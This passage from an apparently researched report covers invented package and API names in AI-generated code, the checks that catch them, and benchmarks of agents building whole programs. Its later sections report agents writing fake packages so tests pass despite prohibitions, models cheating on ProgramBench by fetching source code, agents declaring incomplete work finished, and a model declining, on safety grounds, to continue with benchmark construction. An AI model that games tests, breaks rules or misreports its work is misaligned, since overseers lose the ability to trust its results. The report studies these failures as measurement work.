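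To avoid naming a package that doesn't exist, a model would need evidence that it doesn't exist, and text rarely includes any. Nobody publishes a list of all the names missing from npm. In the training data, a nonexistent package looks the same as a real one that nobody has written about, or one released after the cutoff.

If this is right, models should do better where the full set of names is small and well documented, because they can then learn what is absent. Dasu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The five largest models they tested wrote code for 87% of the fictional npm packages but only 15% of the nonexistent parts of Java's libraries. The npm rate was only slightly below the average for all 17 models, while the Java rate was less than half the average. Java's standard library changes slowly and is thoroughly documented, whereas npm contains millions of packages and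 anyone can add another. Each category had only 6 to 20 requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

Training that rewards guessing may widen the gap between how often models correct typos and how often they reject fictional packages, because correcting a typo lets the model finish the task, while rejecting a package leaves it unfinished. Changes to packages over time matter less here, since `express-fastrouter` never existed.

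### Why different models invent the same names

The five models in Churilov's study came from four companies, yet 104 of the names they invented were common to all five. The most natural explanation is that the models had learned the same naming conventions from much of the same public code. Given the same requests, they should all tend to produce the same name if a convention strongly favors it, but their choices will differ if several names are equally plausible. This fits the 2024 finding that most invented names came from only one model each.

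Models may also invent Python package names because a Python module can have a different name from the package that installs it. The module `sklearn`, for example, comes from the package `scikit-learn`. In JavaScript the two names normally match. A model that has seen a Python module in thousands of import lines may therefore put the module's name in an install command, and every model that learned from those lines could make the same mistake. This would help explain why 88 of the 104 shared names are Python packages, and why all five models invent more in Python than in JavaScript. Some of the difference between the languages may come from correct imports that were counted as invented because Churilov's table of module names didn't cover them.

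Shared training data could also contain the false names. Public code includes misspelled packages, private modules that were never on a registry, and packages that have since disappeared. It now also includes a lot of code written by earlier models, including names they invented. A model that copies one of these names is reproducing its training data, even though the name looks invented. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by searching public training collections for the 104 names, much as Jain and colleagues counted cloud functions in The Stack v2. Names that never appear there would have to come from the models' own use of conventions.

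## What compilers, documentation and search correct, and what they miss

The measured rates of invented names come from models writing code from memory. An agent runs its own code, so it may need only an extra step or two to correct an invented method.

### One missing method, step by step

Suppose an agent is extending the download program to save each page to disk, and writes:

```python
response = requests.get(address, timeout=10)
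response.save("page.html")
```

`save` is a natural name, but the class `Response` has no such method. The repair might go like this:

1. The agent runs the code. Python stops at the second line with an error saying that a `Response` object has no attribute `save`.
2. The agent lists what the installed class offers, either with Python's `dir` function or by opening the library's source file. It finds `text`, `content` and `iter_content`, but nothing that saves a file.
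3. It replaces the call with two lines that open a file and write `response.content` into it.
4. It runs a test that downloads a known page and compares the saved file with the original.

The error message shows that one name is wrong but doesn't give the right one, so an agent that skips the second step may guess again. The installed library is also better evidence than a web page about it, because it is the exact version the program will use.

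The test matters because a name that exists can still be the wrong one for the task. If the agent had written `response.text` to the file, most web pages would have been saved correctly, but an image would have been corrupted. A test that saved only web pages might never reveal this.

### What the detour costs

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured such repairs in 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on problems from Python projects. About 8% of the agents' 120,801 actions relied on something that wasn't there. Missing packages and modules made up 24% of these invalid actions, and missing functions, classes and other names made up 17%. Most of the rest were wrong file paths or badly formed commands to the agent's own editor. Some of the missing names belonged to the project itself. For example, one agent tried to import `env` from a module that defines only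 `Env`.

The researchers followed 1,606 of these mistakes. The agents recovered from 70% of them, taking a median of three steps and about 22,000 tokens. They never retried the other 30%, and went on for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The bad reference may not have caused the failure, since an agent that has misunderstood a project will probably make more bad references too. Nearly a third of the successful runs also contained at least one invalid action.

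Shan and colleagues then built a checker that looks up the files, modules and names in each proposed action before the agent carries it out. In a separate test, 94% of its warnings were correct, and, judging by its scores, it caught about 72% of the invalid actions. Agents that received a warning fixed the mistake at least 95% of the time. On 79 affected tasks, the checker cut running time by 16% and token use by 12%, but it didn't noticeably change how many tasks the agents solved. So in those runs, bad references mostly wasted time, and success depended on other factors.

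### Checking names without running the code

A static analyser reads a program without running it and checks the names in it against the definitions in the installed libraries. It can therefore find an invented method in a branch that no test reaches. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two Python analysers, Mypy and Pyright, on the output of the six older models in their study. The tools detected 14% to 85% of library errors, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

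Many of these "library errors" had other causes, though. After examining 600 failures by hand, the researchers estimated that a static method could catch at most 77% of them in one set of tasks, 71% in another and 49% in the third. Existing tools flagged the right problem in only 38%, 4% and 10% of the failures, respectively. False alarms were also common. In one set, half of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged had no error.

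Python makes this difficult because it doesn't require programmers to declare what kind of value each variable holds. Even good declarations leave out some requirements. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` needs its list of options to be one-dimensional, but the type information the tools used did not record that. A third tool, which the team built from library documentation, missed the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly instead of through the library's name.

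A project can also pass static checks and still not work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 90% of projects passed a Pyright check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the evaluators imported the packages.

Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair faulty programs using Pyright's reports on them. For GPT-4's answers to a set of data-science tasks, the share that ran rose from 77% to 82%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Most of the programs that the repairs got running still gave wrong answers. Without the reports, o3-mini did slightly better on both measures.

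### Allowing only code that type-checks

Software can also apply the rules while the model is writing. Mündler, He and colleagues did this for TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). TypeScript is a form of JavaScript in which programmers can declare the type of each value, such as number or text. Whenever the model proposes a token, a checker works out whether the program so far could still be completed without a type error. If it couldn't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws another.

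In one of their examples, `num` is a number and CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`. The model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile because `parseInt` requires text. The checker blocks that continuation but allows `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. It blocks invented methods in the same way, because it has a list of each type's methods.

On two sets of short problems, this cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% and 56%. The pass rate rose by only about 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on one set. Generation took 39% to 52% longer on average.

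Blocking an invalid name doesn't give the model the right one. When the checker stopped CodeLlama from using a nonexistent `.sort` method, the model wrote `.toString` instead and continued with a long, meaningless chain of calls.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same six models and found that the constraint did harm. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82% of one set of problems when it wrote freely and 72% under the constraint. The two studies' results probably differ because Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only where the model's unconstrained program had failed to compile, so it could not break a working program, while Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program.

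The checker covers only part of TypeScript, and it rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that the real compiler accepted. In one of these, the model called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that it was going to define further down. Programmers often do this, but the checker rejects calls to functions that haven't been defined yet. Under this constraint, the model had to complete `is` as the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests for something else.

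Biagiola and colleagues also tried a constraint that covered all of a simple format for settings files, and it did help. But the TypeScript checker doesn't support imports or programmer-defined classes, so it can't verify calls to outside packages. An agent can get much the same information by running the ordinary compiler after each edit, while still writing its functions in any order.

### Documentation, followed by a check

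Models make far more valid calls to rare functions when the prompt contains the right documentation, as Jain and colleagues found, but somebody or something has to find the right page. Majdoub and colleagues automated this for LangChain and similar frameworks:

1. A model lists the libraries that the task needs.
2. A program searches the web for their official documentation and extracts import lines and short examples.
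3. The model writes the code, with instructions to follow those examples.
4. Another program compiles the code and installs missing packages.
5. A model compares the result with the documentation and sends back corrections. The loop usually ended after about two rounds.

On 300 tasks, this reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and by 55% for Mistral, with three other models in between. GPT-5's invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, but its wrong import paths fell only from 35 to 31. GPT-5 still made 104 library errors, about one for every three tasks. Majdoub and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to sparse documentation and to libraries that interact in complicated ways.

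They also tested DeepSeek-V3 with one part of the system removed at a time. The model made 196 errors with no help and 114 with the full system. Removing the documentation search raised the count to 177, and removing the final comparison raised it to 149. Removing the compilation step made the least difference, with 132 errors. Compiling a Python program checks its grammar, but not whether the methods it calls exist.

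The study reports that with this system, 85% of GPT-5's programs compiled, up from 81%. It calls these programs "correct" but didn't test whether they worked as intended. The installation step is also weak because it checks only that a package is on PyPI before installing it.

### Registries, self-checks and retraining

A registry lookup takes little compute and shows definitively when a package doesn't exist. An agent's harness can enforce the lookup without relying on the model. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool by Bagmar and Saraf that blocks install commands for packages that are misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It stopped 10 of their 11 test attacks. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented package names altogether by monitoring the model's output during generation.

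However, a lookup can't stop slopsquatting. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a lookup with a check for suspicious packages, mainly those with few maintainers or no link to GitHub. In tests with two Llama models, their system flagged 179 package names. Half of these already existed on PyPI, and they conclude that a lookup alone would have missed them.

That is probably an overestimate. At least 54 of the roughly 90 flags on existing packages were for module names such as `pil` and `skimage`, whose packages are called Pillow and scikit-image, so many of the flagged programs may have been fine. Even so, the study shows why a useful check has to cover who maintains a package and whether it is the one the program needs.

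Spracklen and colleagues tried to make the models themselves less likely to invent packages. They tested three methods on two small models from 2023:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The figures show the percentage of package mentions that were invented. For retrieval, the researchers added five short statements to each prompt about what certain popular packages could do. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, and had it try again up to five times if the answer was no. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify every package as valid.

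Further training on answers without invented packages reduced invented packages the most, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 51% to 25%. More accurate package names don't justify worse code, especially when a harness can look up the names. These models are old, and a developer today might be able to do the training with less damage.

### Search helps if the model uses it

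A GitHub address includes both the owner's name and the project's, so when a user asks for a recent project by name alone, the coding assistant has to work out the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such requests in one assistant, Cursor CLI. Four of the models usually searched the web first, and they gave wrong addresses only 1.5% to 8% of the time.

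Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same search tool but used it in only 31% of its runs, and its overall error rate was 71.5%. It was right in every run where it searched and wrong in all the others. The projects were too recent to be in its training data, so without searching it could only guess.

A model with access to a tool may still invent names, because it may not use the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched when Cipollone and colleagues gave it PyTorch tasks. It is safer for the harness to check every new name automatically than to let the model decide whether to check.

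### Errors that survive the loop

The loop offers little protection against slopsquatting, because installing the harmful package produces no error. The agent may soon discover that the package lacks the function it expected and remove it, but the attacker's code may already have run. Although the loop makes invented methods easy to correct, it can make invented packages more dangerous if it installs whatever the program seems to need.

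An agent can also remove an error message without fixing its cause. Matter gave agents small projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a company's private server. SetupX, an agent that prepares projects to run, wrote a fake version of the package to make the tests pass in all 16 runs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus. It still did this in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade it. SetupX has a separate step in which other models look for such problems, but it mostly recorded these runs as successful.

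The fake package is an invented reference that no name checker can find, because every name in the finished project now refers to something. The best remedy in Matter's tests was a direct rule combined with a clear way for the agent to stop and report the problem. With both in place, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked the package in any of the 16 runs in a simple agent built for the study. On Repo2Run, another setup agent, the remedy worked only after Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

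Invented names can also survive in code that rarely runs. Suppose the download program includes this:

```python
try:
    response = requests.get(address, timeout=10)
except requests.TimeoutError:
    response = None
```

Code that catches `requests.TimeoutError` refers to a class that doesn't exist, because the `requests` package calls this exception `Timeout`. Python looks up the name in the `except` line only when the download raises an exception, so the program works until something goes wrong, such as a slow server. An agent that tests it on a fast server will see no error. A static analyser with good information about `requests` would catch the mistake, and in languages such as Java or Rust the compiler checks the names in every branch before the program can run.

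Code that runs without errors can still fail at its task, and this now seems to be the larger problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave an office-skills exam to two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Between 98% and 99% of their code ran, but the better of the two, Codex, scored 68.8%, compared with a reference score of 95.5% for people. The agent loop did help a great deal, since GPT-5.5 scored only about 36% when it had to answer in a single turn. Compilers also don't detect when a function's comments name a well-known algorithm but its body does something simpler.

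The loop is weakest where the agent has little to check its work against. A company's internal system may have no documentation and few tests, and a remote service may ignore a setting it doesn't recognise without returning an error. The agent can write its own tests, but they will probably repeat any misunderstanding it has of the system. Agents also stop checking too soon. Matter cites a benchmark of setting up research code in which 102 of 181 failures came from agents that declared the job done after checking only part of the task.

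### Invented references in finished work

None of these studies counts the invented references that remain in code that a current agent has declared finished. Shan and colleagues measured mistakes during a run, most of which the agents later corrected. The exam results show that nearly all the agents' code runs, so the lines that ran can contain few invented names, but the results don't cover untested branches.

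Agents may also have few chances to invent packages when they work in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of the changes agents submitted added a new package. Agents restricted which versions to use for three-quarters of the new packages, which is good practice. These figures measure how often the risk arises, but not how often an agent chose a wrong or harmful package. They are also of little use for judging new projects, where an agent has to choose every package itself.

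Researchers could measure the remaining errors directly by taking a large sample of finished agent changes, installing the exact library versions each project uses, looking up every external name, and having people examine the doubtful cases. They would need to count fake packages and names in untested branches separately from ordinary bugs. The low rate of crashes suggests that invented references are now uncommon in code that has been run, but nobody can give a reliable figure until someone does this study.

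## Whether agents can build a complete program from a specification

The code that current agents write almost always runs, but a program can run and still lack half of what its user wanted. Researchers now test for this by asking agents to write whole programs instead of single functions. In 2026 the best scores on these tests ranged from 0% to 88%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

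### What a test has to fix

To run the same tests on programs from different agents, a researcher has to specify the interface in advance, meaning the names and inputs through which the tests will use the program. Otherwise, two agents asked for a program that reads TOML, a common format for settings files, might produce a Python function called `load` and a command-line tool. Both could be good work, but no single set of tests could run on both.

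*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) specifies each program in two documents. One describes what the program must do, and the other lists its functions, parameters and errors. The agent chooses everything else. In the TOML task, callers must be able to supply their own converter for decimal numbers. The tests supply Python's exact `Decimal` type and check that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1. A program that first converts 0.1 to an ordinary floating-point number would fail, because that format stores only an approximation of 0.1.

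An existing program can also serve as the specification. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a file is empty, the agent can run the program on one to find out. This settles most questions about the right behaviour, but the agent has to think of the cases to try.

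The researcher also decides which tests the agent can see. An agent that sees every test can write a lookup table of the expected answers, while one that sees none has to judge for itself when the program is finished. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, lets agents run about two-thirds of the tests as often as they like and hides the rest.

Finally, researchers have to decide how much credit an unfinished program earns. Zero2Repo, ProgramBench and MirrorCode count a task as solved only if every test passes, so a program that gets one rule wrong earns no credit. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed can overstate how much of a program works, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark of 150 libraries with a median of 74,000 lines. If 300 tests cover reading a settings file and 100 cover writing one, a program that reads files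 correctly but can't write them still earns 75%.

### Seventeen projects from an empty folder

Zero2Repo, released in October 2026, has 17 tasks based on open-source projects in six programming languages. The projects include a library for one-time passwords, a parser for web addresses and a toolkit for processing human language. The agent starts with the two documents and an empty folder, and has two hours. It can't reach sites that host code, and the package manager won't install the original project. When the agent submits its work, software copies the folder into a fresh environment without internet access and runs the hidden tests there.

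The team tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with one run per task. These are six of them:

| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $196 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 5 h 18 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 10 h 14 min | $178 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, OpenCode | 9 | 13 h 25 min | $85 |
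| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3 |

GPT-6 Astra with Codex took an average of 15 minutes and less than $5 per project. It failed two projects. It passed 505 of 507 tests on a parser for YAML, another settings format, and 308 of 320 on a navigation filter written in C, which no combination solved.

This is strong evidence that assistants can combine many parts into a working program, at least for small projects with precise specifications. The exact success rate is uncertain because there were only 17 tasks. With 15 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99%. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing from the results because it sometimes declined to continue, on safety grounds, while the team was constructing the tasks.

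Both leading models solved three more tasks in one harness than in the other. Some of this difference is probably luck, since each model and harness pair had only one attempt at each task. For instance, GPT-6 Astra solved the YAML task with OpenCode but not with Codex. Even so, a model's score means little unless the harness is known.

Across all 18 combinations, 134 of 306 runs succeeded. In 121 others, the agent submitted a program that failed at least one hidden test. Of these programs, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%.

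The remaining 51 runs did not produce a full result. In 28, the agent ran out of time, and in 19 it stopped without submitting anything. Three hit a token limit, and in one the hidden tests were interrupted. None of the 51 runs used GPT-6 Astra or a Claude model. Failing to finish is therefore common among weaker agents, but the strongest agents' failures come from missing a detail.

An agent could find missed details itself, since the requirements describe the behaviour that the tests check. If it wrote a test for each requirement before submitting, it might turn many of the near misses into successes. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not try this, and they have not yet traced individual failed tests to their causes.

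### Web products that grow by request

Few users write a full specification in advance. They ask for a product, try it, and ask for more. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reproduces this pattern for Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In the benchmark, an agent builds 17 web products modelled on widely used software, each through a series of about 14 requests (241 in total). A second agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans in total. A build counts as working only if it passes every plan.

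The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model produced a fully working product.

Much of this gap is simple arithmetic, the same compounding that makes long programs hard to write. There are 32 plans per product on average. If a model passes each plan with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that a product passes them all is

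0.98³² ≈ 52%

The best observed rate of working products, 65%, is higher than the roughly 52% predicted if failures were independent. Catasta gives 98% and 65% as the highest values among the three models, so they could belong to different models. The comparison still holds, because no model passed more than 98% of the plans and the prediction for each is therefore about 52% or less. Products probably differ in how many plans they have, which would raise the prediction a little. If half had 16 plans and half had 48, it would be 55%.

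A rate above the prediction suggests that failures cluster. For example, a faulty login page could make every plan that starts by logging in fail. A model that fails 2% of plans averages 0.64 failures per product. If all of these failures fall in 35% of the products, each faulty product has about 1.8 failed plans, compared with 1.3 if failures were independent. When failures cluster, the user may be able to fix several with one repair.

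However, the evidence for clustering isn't strong. If a model built each product once, 65% would mean 11 working products, compared with about nine expected under independence. Chance could easily explain that difference.

On the benchmark's eight public products, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one family of models, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. If each product had 32 independent plans, a model would reach 3% by passing about 90% of the plans and 53% by passing about 98%. The failure rate on individual plans may therefore have fallen only about fivefold, while the share of finished products rose almost eighteenfold. By this estimate, the oldest model's products already mostly worked, although hardly any were complete.

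Agents do much worse when each request is a large piece of engineering. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of five to 15 requests that would take hours. Every step starts from the code the agent wrote in the previous ones, so a poor early decision remains in place. The strongest model solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 were not solved by any model. If solving a ten-step chain requires success at every step, a solve rate of 18.5% corresponds to about 84% success per step, which would look respectable in a benchmark that scored each request separately.

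### Rebuilding a program without its source code

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses larger programs. Its 200 tasks come from open-source projects with a median of 8,635 lines of code. These include the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, and the largest has 2.7 million lines. The agent can use any programming language and has up to six hours and 1,000 steps. An agent with access to the source code wrote the hidden tests, usually several hundred per program.

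None of the nine models in the May results rebuilt any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. All the models did better on small command-line tools than on systems such as FFmpeg.

MirrorCode sets the same basic task, in which the agent can run the original program but not read its source code, yet its first results, from June 2026, look very different. Its 25 programs include Unix tools, interpreters and software for biology. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, though every model failed on the most complex programs.

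The same model scored zero on one benchmark and 56% on the other. The benchmarks use different programs, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit that has about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands and is bigger than the typical ProgramBench project.

A more likely explanation is how long the agents kept working. In ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per task, far below the limit of 1,000 steps, and spent an average of $3.81. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls. With no tests to run, these agents had to judge for themselves when they were finished, and they seem to have stopped too early. In MirrorCode, the agent can see from the visible tests what is still wrong. Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251, and one run on another program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Researchers could measure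 the effect of visible tests by giving the same agent the same programs with and without them.

Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. It describes the task as solved, but adds in a note that the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The remaining test involves an unusual use of a command that changes date annotations. Failing it counts as failing the task under the benchmark's rule, though few gotree users would notice the error.

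These scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can rebuild now. Epoch AI has since made its public ranking harder by dropping the small programs. Agents now have to rebuild 15 medium and large programs in two languages each, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, with a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not yet fully solved.

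### How fast the results are changing

The rise from 3% to 53% in ViBench is the clearest measure of progress, because the products and the grading stayed the same. In early 2026, agents in ProjDevBench, which tests whether they can build projects from a description, had about 27% of their submissions accepted. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a March test in which a browser agent clicks through finished web applications, had a best score of 61.8%. By October, the best agent was solving 88% of Zero2Repo. These three tests set different tasks and score them differently, so their results can't be treated as one trend, but they do show that a low score from early 2026 is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of the year.

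### Why working code can still be unacceptable

Most programmers spend more time changing existing programs than starting new ones. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a correct change may still not deserve merging if it has poor tests, touches unrelated code, or ignores the project's conventions.

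Suppose a bug report says that the function `download` waits forever when a server is slow. An agent adds a time limit, and the test passes. But the project also has a function `download_image` with the same fault, and a shared settings file where all time limits belong. A good maintainer would send the change back. The bug report didn't mention either, but a careful programmer would have found both the second function and the settings file by reading the code.

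For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria add weighted marks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

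The 49.1% reflects both how often a model meets the blocking criteria and how many marks it earns when it does, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. A model could reach it by meeting the blocking criteria on 60% of the tasks and earning 82% of the marks on those, or by meeting them more often and earning fewer marks each time.

Compared with version 1.1, the new tasks require changes to 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the criteria are stricter. All the models Cognition compares scored lower on the new version, but the weaker ones lost far more points. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3, an open-weight model, grew from ten points to 28. The larger changes probably account for some of this, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of stricter grading.

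Companies' own software is harder to work on because many of its rules exist nowhere else. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes ten tasks in private code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. In one task, the agent has to add tax to invoices that are going out without it. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside service based on the customer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the outside service rejects an address, the program has to report that and still issue the invoice. The request states these rules, but the agent has to find out from the code how each business is set up and which services to contact.

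Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of these tasks on average over eight runs each, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, resolved 16.2%. The ranking is uncertain because there are only ten tasks, so a single task that suits a model can add up to ten points to its score.

GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's Codex harness both here and in its best Zero2Repo run. It built 15 of 17 projects from an empty folder there but resolved only about a third of the companies' tasks here. The number of parts the agent has to write can't explain the gap, because it has to write all of them when it starts from an empty folder. The companies' tasks require it to fit new code into a system built on many decisions by other people. The scarcity of precise documentation probably matters more than the amount of code, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

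### Have the models seen these programs before?

Benchmark designers usually take their tasks from public code, which models also train on. An agent that rebuilds a well-known parser may be reproducing code from its training data. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took their first 11 tasks from famous projects, and they warn that scores on these are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar code. They gave every project a new name, but a model can still recognise it.

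The results allow a rough check on whether the models relied on memory of famous projects. The four best combinations of model and harness solved 84% of the tasks from those projects and 63% of the other six tasks, or 75% of the other five if we leave out the navigation filter, which no combination solved. Memory may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the models clearly didn't rely on memory of famous projects alone.

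Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorised the programs in MirrorCode. Models rebuilt several programs with no signs of memorisation and failed to rebuild others with such signs. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it helped.

ProgramBench required agents to write in a different language from the original program, which makes it harder to copy remembered code. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, while those of three GPT models rose by 4.2%. The Claude models may have scored lower because they had relied on memory, or because the new language was unsuitable for the task. Memory does not easily explain the GPT models' gains. ProgramBench suggests that models are poor at choosing the best language for a job, so a forced switch sometimes helps.

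Vetto gives another answer to the objection in *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks in the same style. A model that read a program's code during training may not be able to reconstruct that code from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. The comparison is reasonable, but it's only an analogy, and it applies less well when the documentation makes a famous program easy to recognise.

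A model's memory of existing programs helps many users, such as someone who wants another TOML parser. The objection that models rely on memory matters for people who want something new, and for predicting whether agents can build software that nobody has written yet. Private code is the best test of that, and so far scores on it are much lower than on public code.

### Are the tests themselves right?

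A benchmark's tests can check for behavior that the request didn't specify, or pass programs that don't do the job. Both faults affected SWE-bench, which researchers relied on for years. In February 2026, OpenAI said that even SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

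A faulty test does more damage under all-or-nothing scoring, because one wrong test among 500 makes the whole task impossible. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore released a task only after a version of the original project had passed every test. They also planted faults in working programs and checked that the tests caught them. These checks rule out tests that nobody can pass, including those for the navigation filter. But they can't guarantee that the documents mention every behaviour the tests require, so people and models reviewed that separately.

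When the agent can run the original program, it can discover any behaviour that a test might check. An audit of ProgramBench's 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. Gaps in the tests are harder to eliminate. For most of the projects that the team compared, the generated tests run about as much of the code as the developers' own tests, or more. But in some large programs, such as PHP, more than a third of the lines never run during testing.

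Vetto found other problems when it audited the released ProgramBench tasks, including duplicated tests. Duplicates don't change whether a program passes every test, but they distort partial scores because one easy feature can earn the same credit many times. For its own tasks, Vetto makes up to 15 separate attempts to write tests, using five models, and then removes the overlap.

Cognition's experience suggests that even human-written code that a project has accepted makes a poor reference solution. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, because reviewers kept finding subtle faults. During one of these reviews, an agent found a security hole in a project's published code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

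### Shortcuts and time limits

Agents that edit tests to make them pass could do the same in a benchmark, so designers try to keep the tests and the answers out of reach. In one experiment, ProgramBench gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly by looking up the source code. These rates are uncertain, because the nine AI judges that reviewed each run disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for these models. Because of the cheating, ProgramBench blocked internet access in its main test.

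MirrorCode runs the finished program on a separate machine that doesn't contain the original, so that program can't just pass its inputs to the original. MirrorCode also instructed agents to cheat in any way they could, and none succeeded. This is better evidence that the test is hard to cheat than a low rate of cheating among agents that weren't trying, though a more capable model might find a way that these missed.

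*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studied migrations, in which an agent has to move a whole project to different technology without changing what it does. Agents copied the original code, a shortcut that the measures above don't cover. Tests of behaviour can't detect this because the old code passes them too. The benchmark therefore checks first that the agent replaced the old technology, and only then whether the program still works.

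Time limits could make agents look weaker than they are. Zero2Repo's two-hour limit affected some models but not the best ones. Ten of the 28 runs that ran out of time used Qwen3.8 Max. That model solved six of its seven other tasks, so its score of six out of 17 reflects its speed at least as much as its skill.

Other benchmarks allow much more time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes one that gives agents 20 hours per task for work such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. But extra time helps only if agents use it. In ProgramBench, they stopped long before the time limit, and their programs still failed hidden tests.

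## Large programs written by agents, and who designs their parts

Hidden tests check what a program does, but not how its author divided it into classes. The download program needs a `PageArchive` class that no library contains, so somebody has to design it. A compiler or a browser needs hundreds of such parts.

### Outer and inner interfaces

A program's outer interface is what its users and other programs rely on, and its inner interfaces connect its own parts. Someone who rewrites an existing program inherits the outer interface and only has to design the inner ones.

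Mistakes in inner interfaces often show up late. Suppose an agent gives `PageArchive` a method `save(address, text)` that replaces any earlier copy of the page, and all the current tests pass. If the user later wants to see how a page has changed, the agent has to change the method, the stored files and all the code that uses them. Storing each copy with its time from the start would have made this easy, but would have been wasted work if nobody ever asked for it. Current tests can't fully measure the quality of a design, because design is partly a guess about future requests.

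Large programs are hard for agents to write even when the public interface is already designed. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 522 Python packages, removed the code behind their public interfaces, and had models rebuild it. They scored each rebuilt package from 0 (no better than an empty package) to 1 (as good as the original). The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-terra, averaged 0.53 on the smallest packages and 0.13 on the largest.

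### A C compiler by 16 agents

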